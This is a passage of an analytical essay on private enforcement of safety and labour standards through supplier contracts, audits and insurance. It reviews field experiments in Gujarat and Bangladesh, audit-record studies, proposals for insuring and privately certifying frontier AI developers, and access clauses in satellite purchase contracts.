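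A firm can also comply cosmetically, by completing the paperwork without changing what it does. Vandenbergh's example is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems that requires a firm to set goals and keep improving. The firm can set very low goals, however, or cut its emissions per unit while its total emissions grow. Mayer and Gereffi add that suppliers can still evade costly rules, and that buyers may be willing to appear to do more than they do. In that case both sides prefer a clean report to an accurate one, which a simple model of buyer and supplier with opposing interests does not capture.

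The critics have good grounds for saying that a signed code proves very little. Whether private contracting is harmful depends on what it displaces. Weak clauses could do real damage if governments regulate less because companies seem to be handling the problem. Mayer and Gereffi expect private codes to lead to more government regulation in the long run. They think firms such as Nike and Gap, having accepted the costs of a code, have a reason to support laws that impose the same costs on competitors without famous brands.

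### When insurers add discipline

Insurers can push for safety through their own contracts, as space insurers do to some extent. Because an insurer pays for its clients' accidents, it has a reason to inspect them, and to charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But insured clients also have less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its coverage creates.

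In Trout's framework, the potential for such an effect depends on what was already distorting the client's behaviour. One distortion is that a firm can't pay out more than it owns. If a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $50 billion of harm, the threat of a lawsuit reflects at most a tenth of the damage. An insurer that covered the other $45 billion would have reason to care about that share of the harm. Other distortions include races for market share, hopes of a government bailout, and overconfidence. Trout finds the most potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders, and less in accidents that harm a firm's own customers, because customers who fear a product can stop buying it.

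Insurers may not realise this potential. Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence includes insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that competes for clients is tempted to go easy on them, much like an auditor whom the audited firm can replace.

It also helps if the insurer can see what it is insuring. Vandenbergh describes research by Ronald Mitchell on oil tankers, whose owners largely ignored an international limit on how much oily ballast they could discharge at sea. Compliance was far higher with a rule that required ships to carry pollution-control equipment, partly because insurers and the societies that certify ships could check for the equipment during ordinary inspections, and an owner without a certificate could not get insurance. In the model, d was high for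 the equipment rule and low for the discharge limit.

Trout applies the framework to frontier AI and finds several of the distortions there. Safety research has high upfront costs and benefits competitors who did not pay for it, developers are racing for market share, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. He does not expect the market to supply the right insurance by itself. A company has little reason to buy cover for damages it could never pay anyway. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. Ideally they would use one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mandate would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

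The plan depends on the insurer's ability to judge a risk that has no claims history. Some of a developer's precautions, such as controls on who can copy a model, are like the tanker's equipment in that an inspector could check them. An outsider would find it much harder to assess how a new model will behave after release. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, although he states that the company did not fund the research.

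### Ball's private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different private overseer. Government would authorise and supervise several private bodies, and AI developers could choose to join one. The body would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for negligence or other torts.

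For a certified developer, L would be the value of the legal protection it stands to lose. The scheme would therefore attract only developers who think they might otherwise lose such lawsuits. After cases like *Das* and *Doe*, in which courts refused to hold a company responsible for harm that another firm did more directly, a developer's lawyers might not value the protection much. If they did, the people harmed would be giving up something valuable in exchange for the certifier's vigilance.

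Ball and Trout disagree most clearly about competition. Ball wants several private bodies to try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Trout prefers a single insurer. If developers choose their overseer, lax overseers have an advantage unless the government supervises all of them closely, and Ball doubts that a central government regulator could keep up with AI. A single insurer avoids this problem, but it has no rivals to lose customers to if it does the job badly. It does lose its own money when it misjudges a risk, and Ball's certifiers would need some comparable penalty for approving a careless developer.

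### What the evidence should show

These arguments yield predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Audits should change behaviour most when failure costs the supplier orders. In field experiments, factories that only receive visits and advice should improve less than factories whose buyers enforce the results.
2. Where suppliers can hide faults cheaply, audit scores should improve faster than accident rates or other outcomes that the supplier doesn't control. Unannounced audits should find more violations than announced ones.
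3. Violations should be more common in lower tiers, even in chains where the top buyer has a strict code.
4. Buyers should catch more of the faults that would destroy their own product than of the hazards that threaten only workers or neighbours. In nuclear power, aviation and banking, where much of the harm would fall on the public, contracts should work better when the law requires the clauses and somebody checks that the buyer uses them.
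5. Sole suppliers should receive many requests for corrective action and very few terminations. The space industry, with its small number of qualified manufacturers, is a good place to look.
6. When the seller polices the buyer, as a compute provider does with an AI developer, it should suspend small customers more readily than large ones, because a large customer takes more revenue with it when it leaves.

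## Field experiments on audits and buyer enforcement

In the inspection model, compliance depends on audits and penalties. Economists have tested parts of this model in randomised trials. They choose factories by lot to face a stricter regime, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the regime. Two trials in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how accurately auditors reported pollution and how often inspectors visited. In Bangladesh, a coalition of clothing buyers enforced a safety law on some of its suppliers before others.

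A state regulator imposed the penalties in Gujarat, so those trials are only indirect evidence about private contracts. But the auditors were private firms that the audited plants chose and paid, as is common in supply chains.

### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 for plants with high pollution potential. Auditors visit a plant in each of three seasons, sample its wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports. Yet plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a textile factory, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

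Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They studied the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm, putting 233 under new rules and leaving 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

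Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings complied with the law, while the compliance rate in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher.

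The new rules cut these false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate might vary by chance, was 4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, while the engineers found 14% there.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

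Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the average reading at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the comparison plants, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the drop was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 (standard error 0.06). The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

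The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, though not necessarily to below the limit, while plants slightly over it had done little. This is probably because the regulator's enforcement practices made an honest audit report most threatening to the dirtiest plants. When its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

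### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the repeat readings. The sample was too small to test each one separately. There is weaker evidence about two parts of the package. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) relative to the comparison group, after falling the year before. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose clients had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that engineers might re-check those plants too.

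Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could keep the extra money from a higher fee or pass it back to the plant. Repeat readings would do little if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

The case for ending the audited firm's control over the auditor's pay is strong, but the trial supports this change only in combination with independent checks. The package was also fairly cheap, with estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive.

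One objection is that auditors have reputations to protect, especially where a few large firms dominate the market. Duflo and colleagues found some sign of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They doubt that reputation is enough, and point out that concentrated audit markets in the United States have still produced unreliable reports. Another objection is that auditors may need a long time to learn a complicated client's business. Assigning auditors for several years at a time would allow for this without letting clients choose them.

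In a supply chain, the buyer could pay for the audit in the supplier's place. The supplier could then no longer dismiss the auditor, but the buyer may also prefer a clean report. A pooled audit could come closer to the Gujarat design if the customers paid into a common fund, the fund assigned the auditor, and someone else repeated some of the tests. Similarly, an aluminium buyer could take random samples from delivered lots and send them to its own laboratory, so that a supplier like SPI would not control the results.

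The trial lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors they check, so any permanent scheme would need some way to check the engineers too.

### More inspections without better targeting

Alongside the audit trial, the same team and regulator ran a trial of the regulator's own inspections, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at a random set of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

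Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group, which were assigned extra visits, were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, such as plants with emissions five times the legal limit. A buyer that judged the programme by the number of visits and citations would have thought it a success.

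The researchers attribute this to poor targeting of the random inspections. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates heavily on those it suspects. Half of all plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues built a model of this behaviour and estimated that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) also estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group, because random visits seldom reached the extreme polluters who face heavy penalties. These estimates depend on both the model and the experiment.

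Most of the plants that received extra visits had little to fear from them, because the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties for moderate violations. A buyer that audits every supplier once a year may likewise conduct many audits that suppliers have little reason to fear. If it is prepared to punish violations, it could shift some of those audits to suppliers with suspicious test results or a history of late corrective actions.

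Targeting depends on good information. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. More accurate auditors would supply some of the missing information, so the two Gujarat reforms complement each other. A buyer may know even less than the regulator did, especially about lower-tier suppliers, so dropping random audits altogether would be unwise.

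### Buyers enforcing a safety law in Bangladesh

After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted the law, and the government did little to enforce it.

A group of 29 mostly North American buyers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, decided to enforce it themselves. Wal-Mart, J.C. Penney and The Children's Place, the defendants in the Delaware lawsuit, were all members. The American retailers that founded the Alliance had refused to sign the Accord because it involved unions and binding arbitration. Suppliers still faced a serious penalty, because a factory that failed the Alliance's programmes lost all 29 customers at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories this way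 over about five and a half years.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, used the gradual start of the committee programme as an experiment. The study covered 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance enforced the law immediately at 41 of them, chosen at random, and later at the other 43. Four committee members from each factory received two days of training, and the committee then planned the activities the law required. For six months, the factory had to send evidence within a few days of completing each activity. The Alliance checked by phone, email and site visits, and warned that repeated failure to send evidence would move the factory towards suspension.

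Boudreau's team visited the factories at the start, after about five months, and after nine or ten months. Three factories dropped out because the Alliance suspended them over building repairs, and one because it refused a visit, which left 80. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets. The first three rows are indices that each combine several measures, expressed in standard deviations.

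| Outcome | During or just after close monitoring | A few months later |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 (0.06) | +0.22 (0.08) |
| Safety indicators | +0.16 (0.06) | +0.08 (0.07) |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.14 (0.07) | +0.07 (0.09) |
| Total wages paid | −1% (3) | −2% (3) |
| Employment | −1% (2) | +1% (3) |
| Output per hour worked | +4% (3) | −2% (4) |

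Enforcement made the committees more active. At the second visit, 56% of treatment committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of control committees. The buyers were still easy to mislead. In 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme by then, the committee had done no assessment even though the Alliance's records showed one. Boudreau found that a couple of these factories had falsified the record and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

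The safety gains were small and appeared mainly on a checklist that an assessor completed on the factory floor, covering items such as machine guards and protective equipment. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, but only 62 factories had usable records and the result is of borderline significance. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly because factories recorded more minor ones, though the rise could be due to chance. Boudreau had expected something like this, since a stronger committee may make workers more willing to report injuries. An increase in a supplier's incident notices may therefore reflect fuller reporting, not more accidents.

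The committees did not speed up repairs to the factory buildings (an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.08). Boudreau suggests that repairs need large investments and more time, and a quarter of the factories had already finished at least 90% of theirs. The result is still a reason to doubt that better paperwork and more meetings will lead to expensive safety work.

There is no sign that the improvements came at the expense of workers or owners, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. A fall in total wages of as much as 6% could have gone undetected. The evidence on productivity is a little stronger and makes a short-run drop of more than about 3% unlikely.

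Compliance rose much more in better-managed factories. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers had held production meetings with workers before the trial. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the half with more meetings and by 0.08 in the other half. Safety also appeared to improve more in the better-managed half, though that difference could be due to chance. In the half with fewer meetings, workers' job satisfaction and well-being fell during the months of close monitoring.

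A badly run factory may therefore fail to comply even when it has a lot to lose, which the simple inspection model doesn't allow for. Training managers might help, but the programme's own short training doesn't seem to have caused the gains. The trial also can't show how much the threat of lost orders contributed, because control factories remained under the Alliance's ordinary monitoring and faced suspension too. It compared closer and looser enforcement by the same buyers.

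### Rare disasters and powerful suppliers

All three trials studied violations that are common and fairly easy to measure. An engineer can repeat a water sample, and an assessor can see within half an hour whether machines have guards. For violations like these, researchers need only a few dozen or a few hundred factories to tell whether a change in auditing works.

Disasters are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether enforcement prevents them. No worker died in an accident at the Bangladeshi factories during the study. If a deadly fire or collapse struck one factory in 1,000 each year and enforcement halved that risk, the expected number of disasters in a year-long trial with 42 factories per group would be 0.02 in the group with enforcement and 0.04 in the other. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance would require roughly 45,000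 factories in each group, but the Alliance's members bought from only 600 to 700.

Researchers have to use more common problems as a substitute for rare disasters, and these may have different causes. Most of the injuries in the Bangladeshi records were to hands and fingers. Gloves and needle guards prevent many of these injuries, but they would not have prevented the collapse of Rana Plaza. The building repairs were probably the best available indicator of that kind of risk, and enforcing the committee law did not advance them.

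The enforcers were also unusually powerful. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and in the year before the audit trial it had disconnected utilities at about a tenth of the plants. The Alliance included the world's two largest retailers and could take 29 customers away from a factory at once. The results may not apply to a buyer with only one qualified supplier for a part. A trial like these also couldn't easily measure the effect of that buyer's audits, because there would be no similar suppliers to put in a control group.

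## What large sets of audit records show

Companies that buy from factories abroad, and the auditing firms they hire, keep records of tens of thousands of visits, covering far more factories than the trials in Gujarat and Bangladesh. But nobody assigned the auditors or the penalties at random, so it is harder to rule out other explanations for any pattern in the records.

### How common the clauses are

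In 2007 Vandenbergh counted how many large firms imposed environmental terms on their suppliers. He examined roughly the ten largest firms in each of eight sectors, from discount retail to industrial machinery manufacturing, for a total of 74 firms. More than half imposed such terms. These firms tended to be the biggest, and together they made over 78 percent of the group's sales. In discount retail, for example, five of the ten firms had requirements, and those five made $495 billion of the ten firms' $697 billion in annual sales.

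Vandenbergh relied on company websites, securities filings and managers' public remarks, assuming that firms with environmental requirements for suppliers would want to publicize them. This method may have missed some firms. General Electric began putting environmental, health and safety terms in its supplier contracts in 1997 but did not publish them. Of the 41 surveyed firms that filed annual reports with the U.S. securities regulator in 2005, only Wal-Mart mentioned environmental requirements for suppliers in its report.

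The count may also be too high because it includes policies that only guide what a firm buys and never appear in a contract. A duty to meet a standard doesn't always come with an audit right. So "more than half" is the share of large firms that announced a policy, and Vandenbergh warned that nobody could guarantee how strong the standards were.

The survey is also nearly 20 years old. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, repeat the broader claim that thousands of multinationals, including every Fortune 500 company, have adopted programmes to audit suppliers against a code of conduct. But their source for this also dates from 2007, and their paper is mainly about labour standards. A firm can have such a programme but audit very few of its suppliers.

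### What a violation count measures

The number of violations in an audit report depends on how many the factory has, how many the auditor notices, and how many of those the auditor writes down. Suppose a factory has ten violations and an auditor records six. A year later the factory has fixed two, and a better auditor records seven of the remaining eight. The count has gone up even though the factory has fewer violations. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because the factory may have fixed its problems or learned to hide them.

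Violation counts also tend to give minor and deadly faults equal weight. In the data that Short and colleagues used, a locked exit and inadequate first-aid supplies each add one violation to the total. A factory could therefore halve its count without addressing the hazard most likely to kill its workers.

Researchers can separate an auditor's effect on a report from conditions at the factory by sending different auditors to the same factory and comparing their reports. They can also test whether results vary with something that affects the auditor but not the factory, such as the time of day, or check the factory's records for signs of falsification. These methods have been useful, but none measures safety directly, whereas the engineers in Gujarat did measure pollution directly.

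### How the audit team affects the count

Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which asked to remain anonymous. They analysed 16,795 audits conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Most of the factories made clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. The audits recorded violations concerning child and forced labour, working hours, minimum wages, health and safety, discipline, and the treatment of foreign workers and subcontractors.

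The statistical model compares only audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the results. The auditing company said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, a factory's condition had little influence on who visited it, and a difference in the number of violations two teams recorded probably comes from the teams. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how the expected number changed with the features of the audit.

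| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

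Auditors who had taken seven more training courses recorded about one more violation, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors also recorded more violations as they gained experience, but the increase slowed, and the estimates imply that it stopped at around nine years with the company. Short and colleagues had expected a pattern like this because veteran auditors may be more willing to overlook violations they consider harmless. If that is the reason, a veteran's shorter list of violations may be more useful.

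None of these effects is large, but they multiply in the model, so a supplier-paid, all-male team with a returning auditor would record about 17 percent fewer violations than a new, mixed-gender team paid by the buyer. The average factory's recorded violations fell by about 14 percent between its first and second audits. A buyer that changed the team and the payer between those audits could therefore mistake a resulting drop in recorded violations for improvement at the factory.

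The difference between supplier-paid and buyer-paid audits, about 8 percent, looks small next to the effect of the Gujarat reforms, which changed more than who paid. In these audits, buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had less control than a Gujarati plant did. A buyer that pays isn't necessarily impartial either. One industry leader told the Toronto Star, in *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'*, that a brand paying to inspect a factory it wants to do business with is "a bit of the fox guarding the henhouse".

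The result for unannounced visits is weaker than the inspection model predicts, given that factories usually had several weeks to prepare for an announced audit. One possible reason is that some deception needs no advance notice. For example, a manager who keeps a second set of payroll books all year can show them to an auditor who arrives unannounced.

The study's main weakness is that nobody checked whether the extra violations were real. A trained auditor may see more, but may also be quicker to call something a violation. The same doubt applies to *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023), which compared four ways of staffing audits at a global clothing brand. In-house auditors recorded more violations, and Palmarozzo treats this as a sign of higher quality. That is probably right, because outside auditors have many reasons to record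 too few.

Buyers could act on these findings by requiring trained staff and regular rotation of auditors in their contracts with auditing firms, but few do. Managers who hire auditors told Short and colleagues that they choose the firm carefully and then mostly let it pick the team. Several managers at auditing firms said that sending the same people back could make a visit quicker and cheaper.

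### How the inspector's schedule affects the count

The number of violations an inspector cites can also depend on the inspector's previous visit. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a place where compliance was worse or had been getting worse.

Inspectors also become more lenient as the day goes on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, the expected number of citations falls by 3.2 percent with each additional inspection in a day. At that rate, the fifth inspection would produce about 12 percent fewer citations than the first. Inspections that might run past the end of the inspector's shift produce 5.1 percent fewer citations.

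The number of restaurants an inspector has already visited that day doesn't affect how clean the next kitchen is, so the difference in results probably comes from the inspector. This reasoning would fail if inspectors left the easiest visits until last, or if neighbouring restaurants tended to have similar problems. The exact figures may not apply to factory audits, since an auditor may spend a whole day at one plant. But when a buyer ranks suppliers by small differences in their scores, some of those differences are likely to reflect the auditor's schedule.

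### False records

Better auditors and schedules help little if the factory shows the auditor false records. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour-relations scholar at Cornell University, and his team spent two years persuading clothing companies, suppliers and others to share their data. *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, the team's summary in The Conversation, reports that about 45 percent of 40,458 factory audits relied on falsified or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits.

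Those two countries supplied almost four fifths of the audits, so the overall figure mostly describes them. Based on the published numbers, the share in the other countries combined was at most about 30 percent. The Toronto Star gives a different average, 41 percent across 12 countries for audits between 2011 and 2017, and adds Ethiopia to the countries above half. The two figures may cover different countries or average them differently, but both are very high for reports that buyers use to choose suppliers.

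The errors were also systematic. Unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than reliable ones did. A brand that gave more orders to the suppliers with the best scores would therefore tend to reward those with false records. A buyer that acts on audits may do more harm than one that ignores them, which is a serious problem for private enforcement.

Kuruvilla's team deals with the measurement problem by looking at the quality of the information behind each audit. But a good forgery would pass as reliable, so the true share of false records may be higher. "Unreliable" is also broader than "falsified" and may include honest but badly kept books. Outsiders would find it hard to check the classification because the team signed nondisclosure agreements to get the data.

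Sometimes the factory's managers don't know the truth themselves. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), which collects evidence of deception in clothing factories in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, notes that recruiters may conceal abuses from the supplier. An honest manager can then give an auditor a false answer about how the workers were hired. Transparentem draws on its own past investigations and on other groups' research, so it is a better guide to how deception works than to how common it is.

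AsiaGlobal Online points out that auditors have limited power to investigate doubtful claims, and that auditors and the brands that hire them seldom face legal consequences for inaccurate results. An audit clause can partly fix the first problem by giving the auditor a right to copy original files. Fixing the second depends more on the contract between the buyer and the auditing firm, which could make the firm liable for careless work.

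False records matter less where the buyer can test the product. NASA could stretch a piece of SPI's aluminium itself, but no test on a shirt will show how many hours its maker worked. Product tests can't check some safety duties in high-risk industries either. A buyer can't tell from a finished part whether the plant trained its staff properly or kept tired people off the night shift.

### Whether audited factories improve

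In the data that Short and colleagues analysed, auditors recorded on average 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, 2.2 fewer at its third and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. These estimates account for repeat audits that only check earlier problems. The decline could mean that factories were fixing their faults or that they were learning what auditors look for. Comparing different audit teams at the same factory can't show which, because a factory that has become better at hiding violations can hide them from every team.

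A longer-running study of Nike found less progress. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike had put a lot of money and staff time into improving conditions, but monitoring alone appeared to have produced only limited results. *Does Compliance Pay* (Distelhorst and Locke) cites several other studies in which major labour and environmental violations persisted at exporters under private regulation.

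The Nike study's weakness is that its measure of working conditions also comes from audits. The scores would understate the improvement if Nike's auditors became stricter over those seven years, and overstate it if suppliers got better at coaching their workers. The finding of little progress is therefore less certain than the number of factories suggests. Still, the scores are unlikely to have missed a very large improvement, because suppliers had good reason to make them look better.

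Kuruvilla and three co-authors studied outcomes at the Chinese suppliers of a clothing company and a home products company. According to the summary in Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, suppliers with better audit scores did not have fewer violations on wages, working hours, overtime pay or social security. The "decoupling" in the title is the gap between a code's practices and its results.

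The study also goes against the theory of leverage, because compliance was no better where the buyer took a larger share of a supplier's production or where the two firms had traded for longer. The supplier's ownership and location seem to have mattered more. This evidence comes from only two companies in one country, and the buyers may not have used their leverage, so it doesn't show that leverage is useless.

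### Audits combined with something else

Defenders of private auditing can accept most of these findings and reply that audits were never supposed to work alone. The Nike study partly supports them. Locke and colleagues found that conditions seemed to improve considerably when Nike combined monitoring with helping suppliers schedule their work and raise quality and efficiency. A factory that plans its production badly may exceed the limit on working hours to meet a deadline, even if its managers support the code. This fits the Bangladeshi trial, in which compliance rose most in better-managed factories. But suppliers that accept this kind of help may already be more willing to improve, so the help may explain only part of the improvement.

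Some evidence also supports giving workers a larger role. A separate Cornell analysis, mentioned in The Conversation, found significantly better compliance with safety and labour laws where workers could bargain with managers over conditions. Workers are in the factory every day, so they can notice an exit that is usually locked but unlocked for an audit. They can also press for repairs without waiting for the buyer. However, managers who are willing to bargain may run safer factories anyway, which weakens the comparison.

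Groups outside the factory may help in a similar way. *Production Goes Global*, a study of audits of Hewlett-Packard's electronics suppliers, found that compliance varied by region. It argues that where the state is ineffective, companies can raise standards by working with local civil society. Short and colleagues found fewer violations as a country's press became freer, even after allowing for its income and the quality of its regulation. Journalists who can publish without fear make violations harder to hide, although countries with a freer press may also be changing in other ways that protect workers.

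The case for tying purchasing decisions to compliance is strong in theory, but the Bangladeshi trial could not isolate the effect of doing so. Large buyers can use their own records to study it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) uses records on over 1,000 factories that supplied the clothing retailer Gap between 2010 and 2019. It compares factories just above and just below a cut-off between compliance ratings. These factories should be nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the rating. The paper makes this comparison under a largely cooperative programme and under one that included the threat of penalties.

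Even a careful comparison of this kind needs a reliable measure of what happened next. A supplier that expects to lose orders has more reason both to fix its problems and to falsify its records. A buyer that starts to punish bad scores should therefore spend more on checking them.

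## Launch and satellite contracts: the record from space

The buyer of a communications satellite can keep its own engineers in the manufacturer's plant until the satellite is working in orbit, while a clothing brand's auditors may spend only a day or so in a supplier's factory. Satellite buyers have good reason to stay that close, because a satellite usually can't be brought back for repairs. The space industry is therefore a good place to see what buyers gain from much closer access than most auditors get.

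Satellite contracts are mostly private, but American companies sometimes file them with a regulator after blacking out the prices and other sensitive terms. XM Satellite Radio and Boeing Satellite Systems International's *Third Amended and Restated Satellite Purchase Contract for In-Orbit Delivery* (2001) covers two satellites for a radio service. MSV and Boeing Satellite Systems' *Contract Between MSV LP and Boeing Satellite Systems, Inc* (2006) covers three for a mobile communications network. ViaSat (2008) submitted to the Federal Communications Commission its contract with the manufacturer Space Systems/Loral, to prove that it had ordered the satellite it held a licence for.

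### Access to the work

The table compares what Boeing owed MSV with what Loral owed ViaSat.

| Subject | Boeing's duties to MSV | Loral's duties to ViaSat |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to its own plant | Unescorted access at all times | Access on written notice, in normal working hours |
| Visits to major subcontractors | Must write the right into their contracts | Must try to get the subcontractor's written consent |
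| Office for the buyer's resident staff | Yes, for up to five people | Yes, no number given |
| Pre-shipment review | 30 days' notice, and a second review if the satellite fails | The same |
| Defects that show up on other satellites | Must report any that affect MSV's satellites | The same, except for other firms' confidential information |

Boeing also promised MSV access substantially similar to what its other major commercial customers had, so an inexperienced buyer could benefit from terms that a more experienced one had negotiated. Loral promised ViaSat's staff real-time access to test measurements where feasible. That may be more useful than access to the facility alone, since a manufacturer would struggle to alter a reading that the buyer's engineers had already seen.

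Most of these rights are what NASA calls insight. ViaSat could attend every formal project meeting and make recommendations, even about single units, but Loral did not have to follow them. The buyers had oversight at only a few points. A manufacturer needed the buyer's written agreement to depart from the specification. Boeing also needed MSV's approval for major subcontractors, and MSV could insist that Boeing replace an employee after Boeing had looked into the complaint.

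Each buyer paid its inspectors' travel and living costs. MSV's lenders could also visit, with an escort, if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Under ViaSat's contract, an inspection did not count as acceptance, so Loral stayed responsible for anything the inspectors missed.

### Access below the manufacturer

Boeing had to give MSV the strongest access to subcontractors with contracts worth $15 million or more, plus a few others named in the contract. For each of these subcontractors, MSV received three badges for unescorted visits and three for escorted visits. Smaller subcontractors only had to allow escorted visits.

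One of the named subcontractors was ViaSat, which supplied ground equipment for steering the satellites' radio beams. In 2006, ViaSat was to open its plant to MSV, its customer's customer. Two years later, when ViaSat was buying a satellite from Loral, it accepted a contract that let Loral's subcontractors refuse it entry. The difference may reflect bargaining power, since MSV was ordering three satellites and ViaSat one.

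MSV and Boeing Satellite Systems also agreed that MSV had no contractual relationship with any subcontractor, restating the privity rule. As a partial substitute, Boeing had to tell MSV within five working days if it broke a major subcontract in a way that might entitle the subcontractor to end it or claim damages. MSV could then pay the subcontractor and deduct the money from Boeing's price. This could keep parts coming, but it gave MSV no power over a subcontractor that did poor work.

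The access clause covers the plants of Boeing's direct suppliers, which are tier two, but does not mention the plants of those suppliers' own suppliers. Flow-down sheets such as Aerojet Rocketdyne's are supposed to cover those lower tiers, but a metal producer may be several contracts away from the satellite's owner. American export law adds another barrier, because foreign staff may need a government licence before they can enter a plant or see technical data.

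### Design reviews and the decision to ship

Boeing had to hold two design reviews with XM, one for the preliminary design and one for the detailed design. Ten working days before it was ready for each review, Boeing had to send XM the design documents. XM then had five working days to comment. At each review, Boeing had to list every open problem with a timetable and a responsible person, and maintain the list until it had dealt with them all. Five working days is not long to check a satellite design, so a buyer needs engineers who already know the design well.

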